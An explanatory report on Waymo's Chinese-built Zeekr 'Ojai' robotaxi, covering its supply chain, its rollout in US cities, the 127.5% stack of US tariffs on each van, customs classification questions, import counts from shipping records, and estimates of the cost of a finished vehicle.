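# Waymo's Chinese-built Ojai robotaxi and US trade restrictions

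## How the Ojai is built and who supplies what

The Waymo Ojai is a battery-electric minivan that carries passengers in American cities without a human driver. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the taxi service and makes the system that drives the van. The van comes from Zeekr, an electric-car brand founded in 2021 by the Chinese carmaker Geely, whose group also includes Volvo Cars and Polestar.

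Zeekr assembles the van in the Chinese port city of Ningbo, and Waymo turns it into a robotaxi in Mesa, Arizona. The van is subject to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars and to a federal rule that restricts Chinese technology in vehicles that can exchange data with the outside world. Whether Waymo can afford the tariffs and comply with the rule depends a good deal on what Zeekr ships and what Waymo adds.

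### The partnership and the end of the Jaguar

Waymo and Geely announced their partnership on 28 December 2021. Waymo was then running Chrysler Pacifica hybrid minivans and electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, both ordinary consumer cars to which it had added sensors and computers. Waymo (2021) promised a Zeekr vehicle "designed in Sweden specially for autonomous ride-hailing", with a flat floor, a low step and no pillar between the front and rear doors. It said riders would one day sit in a cabin without a steering wheel or pedals.

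Zeekr's announcement, as it appears in Telematics Wire's *Waymo and Zeekr to collaborate on all-electric, fully autonomous ride-hailing vehicle*, said that Zeekr would design and develop the vehicle. Waymo would take delivery in the United States and then install the Waymo Driver, its name for the sensors, computers and software that do the driving. Zeekr's chief executive, Andy An, described the company as a "vehicle supplier" to Waymo's fleet in Autovista24's *Waymo and Zeekr to develop electric, autonomous, ride-hailing vehicle* (2022).

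This split predates both the 100% US tariff on Chinese electric vehicles, from September 2024, and the federal technology rule, from January 2025, so Waymo cannot have devised it to get round either. It may have made the division stricter since. *Waymo Renames Its New Driverless Cars*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher said the company had structured its operations in response to senators' worries about Chinese vehicle technology.

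Waymo also came to need the Zeekr more than it had in 2021. Jaguar discontinued the I-Pace in 2024 (Gizmodo, *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets*), and Waymo received its last delivery early in 2025. In May 2025, Waymo reported a fleet of more than 1,500 vehicles and planned to fit out over 2,000 more I-Paces by the end of 2026 (*Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing*, 2025). George (2026), in *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name*, wrote in January that about 1,000 I-Paces were still on order. Since Jaguar had finished delivering, these were probably cars that Waymo already held and had not yet converted. By August 2026, Waymo had roughly 3,700 I-Paces (Electrek, *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US*). That is close to the total of the 2025 figures, which suggests that few unconverted Jaguars remained.

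Waymo is preparing one other successor, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* noted that it was still in testing at the start of September 2026. Until the Ioniq 5 is ready, the Ojai is the only vehicle Waymo can add to its fleet in large numbers.

### From Gothenburg to Mesa

Geely's engineering centre in Gothenburg, then called China Euro Vehicle Technology and now Zeekr Technology Europe, developed the Ojai on SEA-M, a variant of the Sustainable Experience Architecture. Several Geely brands use this architecture as the shared underpinnings for their electric cars. According to EVmagz, Geely intended SEA-M for robotaxis and delivery vehicles. Zeekr showed a concept version of the vehicle in November 2022.

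Waymo presents the Ojai as a vehicle intended for robotaxi service from the outset, while InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* calls it a heavily modified version of an existing Zeekr. These descriptions are compatible. George writes that the van shares a good deal of hardware with other Zeekr models, but that Zeekr makes it only for Waymo.

Production in Ningbo started in December 2024. US certification documents list a 268-horsepower motor driving the rear wheels and a 93-kilowatt-hour battery. George gives 76 kilowatt-hours, based on earlier press reports, but the certification figure is safer to use. Waymo has not published the vehicle's range.

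The Ojai is already a car when it leaves the Ningbo factory, though several accounts make it sound like less. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* refers to "stripped-down bodies". A post on an investors' forum, *Waymore Introduces Its New RoboTaxi*, uses the word "gliders", which usually means vehicles without an engine or motor, but it lists the battery and motors among the parts that Zeekr supplies. The register of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists Zeekr as a "Completed Vehicle Manufacturer" of battery-electric passenger cars. Regulators use that category for makers whose vehicles need no further manufacturing to perform their intended function. The entry is for the company and doesn't name a model, but it fits a van that can already move, steer and stop.

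The vans cross the Pacific to the Port of Los Angeles. They are listed under Zeekr's internal code, CM1e, on bills of lading, the shipping documents that list a cargo and its sender, according to Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco*. From the port they go to Mesa, near Phoenix, where Waymo has a 239,000-square-foot plant with Magna International, a Canadian car-parts supplier. Reuters' *Waymo partners with Magna for new vehicle factory in Arizona* (2025) reported that the plant would handle both Jaguars and Zeekrs. Waymo names Magna as its partner there but does not say which jobs Magna's workers do.

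Workers at the Mesa plant install the Waymo Driver, which must pass checks before the car can carry anyone. Waymo says a finished car for the Phoenix fleet drives itself out of the building and can pick up its first passenger less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities go to a local depot and can enter service within hours of arriving. These timings date from May 2025, when the plant was building I-Paces. Waymo says the plant can build tens of thousands of vehicles a year at full capacity.

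### What arrives and what Waymo adds

The base vehicle is the vehicle as Zeekr ships it, before it reaches Mesa. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators in February 2026 that the imported vehicles have "no smarts, no connectivity", according to the Washington Free Beacon. In the same article, Teicher said that Waymo develops and installs "the software, sensors, and computing systems" in America.

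| Part | Supplier | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| Body, cabin, battery, motor | Zeekr | Press accounts agree, and Waymo does not dispute it |
| Brakes, steering, low-level control units | Zeekr, by inference | A vehicle that arrives complete needs them |
| Cameras, lidars, radars, microphones | Waymo | Waymo's account; the sensors are visible on finished vans |
| Driving computers and software | Waymo | Waymo's word |
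| Communications equipment | Waymo | Waymo's word |
| Nothing in the base vehicle able to communicate | – | Waymo's word |

Public descriptions of Zeekr's share name only large parts such as the body and battery. None lists the brakes, the steering or the small computers that run them, but these almost certainly come from Ningbo. An electric car needs electronic control units to manage its battery and motor, and the Waymo Driver needs a system in the vehicle to carry out its braking and steering commands. Waymo (2026) says it works with carmakers so that their base vehicles arrive "Waymo Driver ready", which suggests they already include such a system.

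Recall records give firmer evidence that the base vehicle contains software. In February 2025 Zeekr recalled one of these vans in the United States three times for failing federal safety standards. It fixed one fault with a stop in a seat rail, another with new chutes in a rear pillar, and the third with a software update. Since the van has software, Peña's "no smarts" is best read as meaning that the base vehicle has no self-driving system, which is also how Waymo puts it in its more careful statements.

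The claim that the vans arrive without Chinese communications equipment is harder to test from outside the company. Electrek, Gizmodo and Newmobility.news state it as fact, but none cites an inspection or a teardown, and Axios attributes it to Waymo. Nothing contradicts the claim, and Waymo has an obvious legal reason to make sure it is true, but it remains the company's description of its own imports.

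Waymo has published much more about the parts it supplies. The Ojai carries the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, with 13 cameras, four lidars, which measure distance with laser light, and six radars. The fifth-generation system on the I-Pace has 29 cameras and five lidars. Electrek puts the overall reduction at 42%, which matches a drop from 40 sensors to 23 if the I-Pace also has six radars. External microphones pick up sirens and railway crossings, and small wipers and heaters keep ice and road grime off the sensors. The cameras have 17-megapixel chips, and Waymo says this resolution lets it use fewer of them. Chris Bonelli, another Waymo spokesman, told George that the smaller number makes the vehicle cheaper to produce in quantity and simpler to manufacture.

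The Washington Free Beacon paraphrases Peña as saying that Waymo's sensors are manufactured in the United States. Waymo wrote in 2025 that it designs and assembles its technology there, which is a weaker claim because the parts could come from anywhere. In its description of the sixth-generation system, Waymo claims domestic manufacture only for the lidar's core components, which it says come from California, and gives no origin for the radar chips or camera sensors.

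The van has four usable passenger seats, three screens, braille labels and sliding doors on both sides. It also has a steering wheel, which the early prototypes lacked. The Next Web describes the wheel as removable, but Waymo has not offered the public the cabin without driver's controls that it promised in 2021. Waymo promises faster charging than the I-Pace, a larger battery and a modular design that makes repairs easier, according to Electrek.

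### A new name and a staged launch

In January 2026, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, Waymo renamed its Zeekr RT van the Ojai (which sounds like "oh, hi"), after a small town in the hills above Los Angeles. Bonelli explained that American consumers do not know the Zeekr brand well. The Washington Free Beacon saw the change as an attempt to hide a Chinese supplier, and even the friendlier CleanTechnica, in *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go*, suspected some unease about the association. Waymo may well have preferred a name with no Chinese carmaker in it, but three weeks after the renaming it told California regulators, in a footnote to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), that the Ojai is the Zeekr platform under a new name.

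Waymo filed that letter because two California agencies share authority over robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where a driverless vehicle may operate, and it approved the Ojai on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the operator may charge for rides, and Waymo applied to it on 28 January 2026. While the application was pending, the first riders were Waymo's own staff, who began taking driverless trips in February.

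On 28 May, Waymo announced free public rides for selected users in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Electrek says the early-access rides began that day, but Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) said they would start "in the coming weeks", and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) also described them as still to come. According to Newmobility.news, the rides were free because Waymo did not yet have the CPUC's permission to charge.

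That permission took effect on 14 August, according to the CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026). Waymo had in the meantime sent the commission more information about keeping unaccompanied minors out of its cars and about rider safety when service breaks down. Five days after the approval, Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Washenko reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026). The app sent whichever suitable vehicle was nearby, and riders could not request an Ojai.

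Denver and San Diego followed on 1 September, the first cities where Waymo uses only Ojais. Tampa opened the same day with I-Paces. Since October, Waymo has also been sending Ojais at random to selected riders in its other cities. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, including San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

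The number of Ojais in service is less certain because Waymo does not disclose exact fleet figures (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It did report just over 100 in May and more than 300 in early August. In mid-August, nearly 1,000 Ojais were waiting at the Mesa plant, and Gizmodo put the number of finished ones at more than 600.

Axios put Waymo's whole fleet at more than 4,000 vehicles on 1 September. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, estimated 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas on 20 October. If the I-Pace fleet was still about 3,700, Ojais were a small minority, roughly 300 to 800 vehicles. At one San Francisco depot on 7 October, however, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 102 Ojais and 98 I-Paces, the first time Ojais had outnumbered I-Paces there.

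Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites the news site Semafor's interviews with people familiar with the plans. To reach the first target from its October total, Waymo would have to add at least 3,500 vehicles in about ten weeks. Nearly all of them would have to come from Ningbo, because Jaguar's deliveries were over and the Hyundai was still in testing as recently as September.

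## The tariffs on each imported Ojai

Since April 2025, three duties have applied to an electric car built in China: the ordinary 2.5% duty on passenger cars, a 100% tariff under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and a 25% tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. US customs calculates each duty on the value the importer declares for the car as it arrives, so the percentages add up to 127.5% and do not compound. On a van declared at $38,000, the reported value of an Ojai, the duty is $48,450.

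Press reports give two totals for the tariffs on each Ojai, often citing the same Forbes article of 2 August 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* gives 102.5%, as does an August 2026 news item from AutoTechInsight. Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* gives 127.5%, as do Electrek, Newmobility.news and Santana, in *Waymo imports 3,200 Chinese EVs for robotaxis*. The lower total omits the 25% Section 232 tariff, so it is too low for any van that arrived on or after 3 April 2025.

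### How the duties add up

The United States charges the ordinary duty on cars from most of its trading partners. ABS News Service's *CBP Issues Updated Entry Filing Guidance on Replacement Duties* (2025) gives it as 2.5% in an example about a Japanese car, and the same rate applies to electric cars. This duty alone would add only $950 to a $38,000 van.

Section 301 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to impose duties in response to another country's unfair trade practices. USTR opened an investigation in 2017 into how China obtains foreign technology, and the first duties followed in July 2018. On 14 May 2024, President Biden ordered an increase in the Section 301 duty on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%. USTR's *Notice of Modification* (2024) applied the new rate to cars entering the country from 27 September 2024. The notice covers the tariff code that fits the Ojai, 8703.80.00,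 which is for passenger vehicles propelled by an electric motor.

Some companies and groups asked USTR for lower duties on slow vehicles or on those not ready for public roads. USTR refused because it wanted to cover a wide range of vehicles with "high-tech motors and batteries". An importer would probably struggle, then, to argue for a lower duty on the Ojai because it cannot yet work as a robotaxi when it arrives.

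USTR also refused a commenter's request to spare electric buses ordered before the increase, although it exempted certain port cranes under contracts signed before 14 May 2024. Waymo and Geely had announced their partnership in 2021, before that date, but there was no similar exemption for cars. Waymo could not have applied for an individual exclusion either, because USTR opened that process only to manufacturing machinery in chapters 84 and 85 of the tariff schedule, and cars are in chapter 87.

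The Section 232 tariff has a different legal basis, national security, and applies to cars from all countries. President Trump ordered it on 26 March 2025, and it took effect on 3 April. The Federal Register's *Proclamation 10908* (2025) includes minivans among the vehicles covered and makes the 25% payable "in addition to any other duties". U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Import Duties on Certain Automobiles* (2025) lists code 8703.80.00 and states that other duties still apply. The 25% is therefore added to the full Section 301 tariff.

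Some countries have since negotiated lower car tariffs. According to S&P Global, the tariff is now 15% on cars from the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and 10% on the first 100,000 from Britain. The Ojai's design work in Gothenburg does not qualify it for the European rate, because Zeekr builds the van in Ningbo and customs treats it as a Chinese product. The proclamation also lets importers subtract American content from a car's value, but only if the car qualifies under the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. In any case, Waymo adds its American equipment after the van clears customs.

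### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

From April 2025 to February 2026, the tariff bill for each Ojai was probably higher than either press figure. President Trump imposed further tariffs in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law on national emergencies. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, his "reciprocal" tariffs of that April did not apply to goods subject to the car tariff. A separate emergency duty on Chinese goods had no such exemption for cars. It was 10% from February 2025, 20% from March and 10% again from November. In April 2025, Executive Order 14289 stopped some of the new tariffs from being added together on the same goods, but its list did not include this duty.

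Tariffs on a van imported in the summer of 2025 would therefore have totaled 147.5%, or $56,050 on a value of $38,000. The following winter, they would have totaled 137.5%, or $52,250. None of the press accounts of the Ojai's tariffs mentions this extra charge.

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency tariffs were unlawful, and the government ended them on 24 February, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The ruling did not affect the Section 301 and Section 232 duties on Chinese goods, according to China Briefing's *US Supreme Court Strikes Down Trump’s Tariffs*. The total tariff on a newly imported Ojai therefore fell to 127.5%.

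The ruling also raised the possibility of refunds for duty already paid. Great Lakes Customs Law's *The Tariff Whiplash* (2026) cites a congressional estimate of lost revenue that assumes importers will be refunded. For a van charged the 20% emergency duty, the refund would be $7,600. There is no public evidence that anyone has claimed one for an Ojai.

The government replaced the emergency tariffs with a worldwide 10% duty under Section 122 of the Trade Act. That duty does not apply to goods subject to a Section 232 tariff, according to EY (2026), so it did not increase the tariffs on the Ojai. Without an act of Congress, it could last only 150 days, until late July.

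USTR opened a new set of Section 301 investigations in March 2026, which could still lead to more duties. Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker* lists a new Section 301 duty on Brazilian goods, in force since 22 July, that exempts goods subject to a Section 232 tariff. A new duty on China with the same exemption would leave the Ojai's total at 127.5%. The total for vans landed after August is correct only if the duties on Chinese cars have not changed further.

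### The duty on a $38,000 van

Customs value is normally the price paid for goods sold for export to the United States, excluding international shipping and insurance. Carscoops, citing Forbes, attributes the figure of about $38,000 to US import declarations. CleanTechnica gives $38,000 to $38,500, while Newmobility.news uses what it calls a hypothetical Chinese price of $39,000.

These figures are close, but they come from the same reporting, so they are not independent. Importers' declarations to customs are confidential, and the ship manifests that the government releases do not normally include prices. The $38,000 is best treated as an estimate. Carscoops supports it with the van's $39,000 sticker price in China, an odd comparison because Zeekr makes the vehicle only for Waymo.

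The table uses $38,000 throughout and leaves out the 2025 emergency duty. "Landed cost" here means customs value plus duty, without freight, insurance or port fees.

| Date of entry | Ordinary duty | Section 301 | Section 232 | Total rate | Duty | Landed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 27 September 2024 | 2.5% | 25% | – | 27.5% | $10,450 | $48,450 |
| 27 September 2024 to 2 April 2025 | 2.5% | 100% | – | 102.5% | $38,950 | $76,950 |
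| From 3 April 2025 | 2.5% | 100% | 25% | 127.5% | $48,450 | $86,450 |

The duty on one van today equals what the whole van, duty included, would have cost to import in the summer of 2024. In Newmobility.news's example, a van valued at $39,000 costs nearly $89,000 after duty. At the current rate, each $1,000 of error in the customs value changes that total by $2,275.

Waymo had little chance to use the old rate. The increase took effect more than four months after Biden's order, but Zeekr did not start production in Ningbo until December 2024, and the vans that arrived earlier were for testing. In August 2024, Hawkins reported in *Waymo’s Chinese-made robotaxis face new headwinds thanks to Biden’s tariffs* that the first had reached the United States earlier that year. Waymo would not tell Hawkins how many it had imported or whether the tariffs would change the number it planned to deploy.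 "We are monitoring the tariffs closely," its spokesman Ethan Teicher said, adding that Waymo had no news about when the public could ride in the vehicle.

Waymo's announcement of its sixth-generation system that summer did not directly address the tariffs, as AutoTechInsight noted, although a lower vehicle cost was one of the system's main attractions. Teicher's remark shows that Waymo knew of the increase before production began, but not what it intended to do about the tariffs.

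It is also unclear who pays customs. The importer of record is legally responsible for the duty, and CleanTechnica quotes a CarNewsChina report that the customs records do not name Waymo as the recipient. Zeekr or an agent could pay the duty and pass it on in the price. Headline writers assume Waymo ultimately bears the cost, and it very probably does, but neither company has published the terms.

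### Whether Waymo avoided the tariffs

The August 2026 reports on the Ojai from Carscoops, CleanTechnica, Electrek, Gizmodo and Newmobility.news do not allege that Waymo sought to avoid the tariffs. Electrek's "workaround" and Gizmodo's "solution" both refer to importing the vans without Chinese connectivity equipment and sensors, which addresses the Commerce Department's restrictions on vehicle technology rather than the tariffs. Electrek writes that Waymo is willing to "eat" a 127.5% tariff, and Gizmodo mentions that steep tariffs still apply.

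In May, The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* claimed that the 100% tariff applies to a value of only $10,000 to $20,000 per van, because Waymo imports "stripped-down bodies rather than finished consumer vehicles". At today's full rate, the duty on that value would be $12,750 to $25,500, compared with $48,450 on a value of $38,000.

The article's figures do not support the lower range. The Next Web puts the cost of Zeekr's base vehicle at about $38,000 and lists the Waymo Driver hardware separately, at less than $20,000. The $38,000 therefore already excludes Waymo's equipment, and deducting the equipment again would count the same reduction twice. The article cites no customs declaration or ruling for the lower range, and the value reported from import declarations in August is close to $38,000.

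US law provides penalties for understating the value of an import, such as declaring $15,000 for a van bought for $38,000. There is no evidence that Waymo or Zeekr did this.

Importing the van without the Waymo Driver still reduces the duty, because customs charges duty on the value of what arrives. If Zeekr fitted $20,000 worth of sensors and computers in Ningbo, the customs value would rise to about $58,000 and the duty to $73,950. Installing the same equipment in Arizona keeps the duty at $48,450, saving $25,500 per van, although the importer pays the full tariff rate either way.

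The actual advantage is probably smaller. US law lets importers deduct the cost of some American-made components assembled into a product abroad, so duty might not have applied to the full cost of a Driver made in the United States and installed in Ningbo. Duties can also apply to equipment that Waymo imports for use in Mesa. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Import Duties on Certain Automobile Parts* (2025) sets a 25% tariff on certain car parts from 3 May 2025, and USTR raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% that year.

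The saving probably does not explain the division of work either, because the companies announced it in 2021, when the total duty on a Chinese electric car was 27.5%.

The $38,000 customs value could even be too low. American law requires importers to add the value of certain help that a buyer gives a foreign manufacturer free or below cost, including tooling and foreign design work. Engineers in Gothenburg developed the Ojai, and a factory in Ningbo needed tools to build it. If Waymo paid for some of this separately, part of that money may belong in the customs value of each van. The companies have not disclosed how they shared the development costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reported value is complete.

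### Whether customs sees a vehicle or parts

A low value reduces the amount on which customs charges the 127.5%, whereas a different tariff code could change the rate itself. An importer would have good reason to prefer the code for parts. The Section 301 duty on Chinese car parts is generally 25%, and USTR set the same rate for electric-car batteries imported separately. Many parts are also subject to a 25% duty under Section 232. With an ordinary duty of around 2.5%, the total would be roughly 52.5%, or $19,950 on goods worth $38,000. This is $28,500 less than the duty on a complete van of the same value.

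Under the tariff schedule's General Rule of Interpretation 2(a), customs classifies an unfinished article as the finished one if it already has the finished article's "essential character". The World Customs Organization's explanatory notes, which American customs officials consult but need not follow, give the example of a motor vehicle without an engine or interior fittings, which is still classified as a motor vehicle.

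The Ojai arrives much nearer completion than that, almost certainly able to move, steer and stop. Its tariff code covers passenger vehicles propelled by an electric motor, whether a person or a computer drives them. The missing Waymo Driver is essential to a robotaxi but not to a passenger car. Neither Waymo nor the press cites a customs ruling on the Ojai, but judging by the public description of the van, customs seems very unlikely to classify it as parts.

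The Next Web's use of the word "bodies" matters because vehicle bodies have their own heading in the tariff schedule. An empty shell without a motor or battery could fall under that heading, but Zeekr ships much more than a shell.

Shipping the van in pieces would not by itself avoid the tariffs on a complete vehicle. Rule 2(a) also covers a complete or nearly complete article that arrives unassembled, so a container with all the pieces of an Ojai would normally count as an Ojai. The 2025 car tariff proclamation in the Federal Register temporarily exempted individual parts that qualify under the agreement with Canada and Mexico, but expressly denied this exemption to "automobile knock-down kits or parts compilations".

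To pay the rates for parts, Waymo or Zeekr would have to import components in genuinely separate shipments and build the car in America. The work Waymo describes at Mesa is installing its driving system in an existing vehicle. There is no evidence that anyone has declared the Ojai as parts.

### Zones, refunds and test vehicles

A foreign-trade zone is a site in the United States where a company can store or process imported goods before paying duty on them. Traditionally, a manufacturer could also bring in components that carry a high duty, make them into a product with a lower one, and pay the lower rate when the product left the zone.

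The Ojai cannot get that advantage under the rules for both large tariffs. Foreign goods covered by them must enter a zone in "privileged foreign status", which fixes their classification on admission. A Chinese electric van that entered a zone at Mesa would still count as a Chinese electric van for customs purposes when it left with Waymo's sensors on its roof. U.S. Customs and Border Protection also applies the duty rate in force on the day the goods entered the zone.

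A foreign-trade zone could still let a company delay paying the duty. Nearly 1,000 Ojais were waiting at Mesa in mid-August 2026. At $48,450 each, the duty on 1,000 vans is about $48 million, which a company could keep until it put the vans into service. A van that left the zone for another country would generally owe no US duty. Waymo has not announced that its Mesa plant is in a foreign-trade zone, and none of the reports on its imports describes one.

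In principle, a zone could also have preserved the old 25% Section 301 rate for a van admitted in privileged status before 27 September 2024. Only a few early test vehicles could have qualified, given when production began.

Importers who re-export goods can sometimes get a refund of the duty, known as drawback. The 2025 proclamation bars drawback of the Section 232 tariff, so $9,500 of the duty on a $38,000 van can't be refunded this way. The ordinary duty remains refundable, as the Japanese example from ABS News Service shows, and customs has also generally allowed drawback of Section 301 duties.

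Drawback is of no use for most Ojais, since Waymo imports them to carry passengers in American cities. Drawback on unused goods requires that the importer has not used them in the United States, so a robotaxi that has spent two years in Phoenix would not qualify. A van that Waymo fitted out in Mesa and then exported directly might qualify under the separate rules for manufactured exports. Waymo is testing I-Paces in London, according to Newmobility.news, but there is no evidence that it has exported Ojais or claimed drawback on them.

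The early test vehicles were more likely to avoid duty. Chapter 98 of the tariff schedule exempts prototypes imported in small, non-commercial numbers and used only for development, testing or quality control. The customs guidance on the Section 232 tariff leaves most Chapter 98 provisions in force. Waymo could have used this exemption for vans it imported to test its sixth-generation system, though it has never said whether it did. The exemption would not cover an Ojai imported to carry paying passengers.

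## What shipping records show about imports and cost

Waymo has not said how many Ojais it has imported. An analysis by the trade-data firm ImportGenius, published by Forbes on 2 August 2026, found that Zeekr had shipped more than 3,200 vans with the code CM1e through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, including more than 2,600 in 2026. At $48,450 per van, the tariffs would total about $155 million. When the article appeared, Waymo was carrying passengers in just over 300 of the vans.

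### How ImportGenius counted the vans

ImportGenius counted 3,200 vans, using only bills of lading that explicitly identify Zeekr or the vehicle model. Newmobility.news explains that this is a minimum, because the count misses any vans an agent shipped under a vaguer description.

The shipping records do not name Waymo as the recipient, so its role is inferred from Zeekr having no other known American customer for the vehicle. A collision report published by the California DMV (2026) supports this inference. It lists Waymo LLC as the operator of a 2025 "Zeekr CM1e", the model named in the shipping records, in Los Angeles on 25 January 2026. The report can't show that all 3,200 vans went to Waymo, but a second American buyer of thousands of purpose-built robotaxis seems very unlikely.

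The count far exceeds what people in the industry had expected. They had thought the tariffs would limit Waymo to 1,000 imports at most, according to *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The same article puts the average at about 300 vans a month. That is a little low for 2026, because 2,600 vans in seven months is about 370 a month.

Later figures suggest that this pace continued. At the start of September, Axios reported that MoffettNathanson, a research firm that tracks shipping data, projected 5,000 Zeekr imports by the end of the year. In October, Herger cited a New York Post report that Waymo planned to have imported 5,100 in total by then. To reach either figure from 3,200, Zeekr would have to land 360 to 380 vans a month from August to December, almost exactly the rate of the first seven months. Both are year-end expectations, so neither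 confirms how many vans arrived after July.

### Why most of the vans were not in service

In early August, roughly 2,900 of the imported vans were not yet carrying passengers. Nearly 1,000 of these were at the Mesa plant, and the locations of the other 1,900 or so are not public. They could have been in storage, at depots in other cities or in use as test vehicles, and Carscoops called the split "anyone's guess".

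The gap between vans imported and vans in service had probably grown by late October. If imports continued at 370 a month, about 4,200 vans would have arrived by then, while Waymo had an estimated 300 to 800 in service.

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that the Mesa plant converts vans more slowly than they arrive. In June, the Autonomy Markets podcast episode *Is Waymo's Lead Becoming Insurmountable* put the plant's output at roughly 250 vehicles a month, while 370 vans were arriving. At these rates the backlog would grow by at least 120 vans a month, and by more if some of the 250 were Jaguars, which the plant was also converting. But capacity cannot explain all of the delay, because more than 600 finished Ojais were parked outside the plant in August.

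Waymo may have held back some of the finished vans until mid-August, when California gave permission to charge for rides. No source says so, but using hundreds of vans for free rides would have made little sense. The wait for the permit could not have delayed vans meant for Phoenix, and it does not explain why so few Ojais were in service two months after the permit came.

Politics may also have limited where Waymo could send the vans. Grayson Brulte, a host of the podcast, argued that Waymo was sending Jaguars to Republican-leaning states and Zeekrs to Democratic-leaning and contested ones. The September launches fit this pattern, since only Tampa got Jaguars. But Waymo has sent Ojais to its other cities since October, so any such policy was temporary.

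Waymo could also be building up stock before Congress bans vehicles made in China. Electrek used the word "stockpiling" in August, but it was describing Waymo's expansion and did not mention a ban as the motive. The imports are consistent with ordinary expansion. Waymo has about 3,700 Jaguars, so it needs about 4,300 Ojais to reach its target of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. Importing 5,100 would cover that and leave 800 for testing and repairs. Waymo may have set an ambitious target partly because it feared a ban, but there is no public evidence either way.

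At a landed cost of $86,450 each, the 2,900 vans outside passenger service in August tied up about $250 million. To reach 8,000 vehicles, the Mesa plant would need to finish about 1,500 a month from late October, six times its reported output in June. Finished vans already in storage would help, but probably not enough to reach that total.

### What a finished Ojai costs

Press estimates of the cost of a finished Ojai start from a customs value of about $38,000, then add duty and the cost of the Waymo Driver, Waymo's hardware and software. Carscoops, following Forbes, uses the full 127.5% duty and $25,000 for the Waymo Driver, for a total of about $111,500. CleanTechnica also uses $25,000 but applies the outdated 102.5% rate, for a total of about $103,000. Axios repeats a TechTimes estimate of $78,000 after tariffs plus roughly $20,000 of equipment, or about $98,000. At the full duty, all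 three estimates would be between about $106,000 and $112,000.

These sums are probably too low, because they cover little or none of the work at Mesa. CleanTechnica notes that its $25,000 estimate excludes installation. Workers also have to calibrate and test the sensors, and the plant costs money to run.

Morgan Stanley's estimate of $125,000 looks more cautious but seems to leave out the duty. Molla, in *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*, breaks it down into about $38,000 for a similar Zeekr at retail and about $85,000 for the driverless equipment. Adding the duty would bring the total to about $171,000. The bank may have included the tariffs in the $85,000, which would leave about $37,000 for equipment and installation, close to the press figures. But Molla describes the whole $85,000 as the cost of the upgrades.

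Molla puts the I-Pace at about $75,000 and its fifth-generation system at $120,000 to $130,000. These figures are the basis for the usual combined total of $200,000.

| Estimate | Vehicle | Duty | Waymo's equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojai, lowest press sum | $38,000 | about $40,000 | $20,000 | about $98,000 |
| Ojai, press sum at full duty | $38,000 | $48,450 | $25,000 | $111,450 |
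| Ojai, Morgan Stanley | $38,000 | none listed | $85,000 | $123,000 |
| Ojai, Morgan Stanley plus duty | $38,000 | $48,450 | $85,000 | $171,450 |
| I-Pace, usual estimate | $75,000 | none listed | $120,000–130,000 | $195,000–205,000 |

Electrek expects the finished Ojai to cost less than half as much as the I-Pace. Only the lowest total in the table is below half, and it uses the wrong duty rate. At the full rate, the total based on press figures is 56% of the I-Pace's $200,000 cost, and Morgan Stanley's estimate with duty is 86%.

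Even the 56% may be too favorable to the Ojai, because the two figures being compared seem to include different costs. The Next Web reports that the sixth-generation hardware should cost less than $20,000, a reduction of more than 50% from the previous generation. If so, the older hardware cost over $40,000, far less than the $120,000 to $130,000 in the usual I-Pace estimate. The larger amount presumably includes labor and other costs that the $20,000 leaves out.

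An I-Pace would cost roughly $115,000 or a little more for the car and its hardware alone. SelfDrivingCars360, a minor source, similarly estimates that buying and converting one costs over $120,000. On the same basis, an Ojai costs about $106,000 after duty, so the saving could be closer to $10,000 than to $90,000.

The Ojai's cost advantage depends heavily on the I-Pace estimate. If a finished I-Pace cost $200,000, the Ojai is cheaper unless Waymo spends more than $113,550 per van on equipment and installation, and no estimate is that high. If the I-Pace cost $120,000, that limit falls to $33,550. The Ojai would still be cheaper according to the press calculations, but much more expensive than the I-Pace using Morgan Stanley's figure for the equipment.

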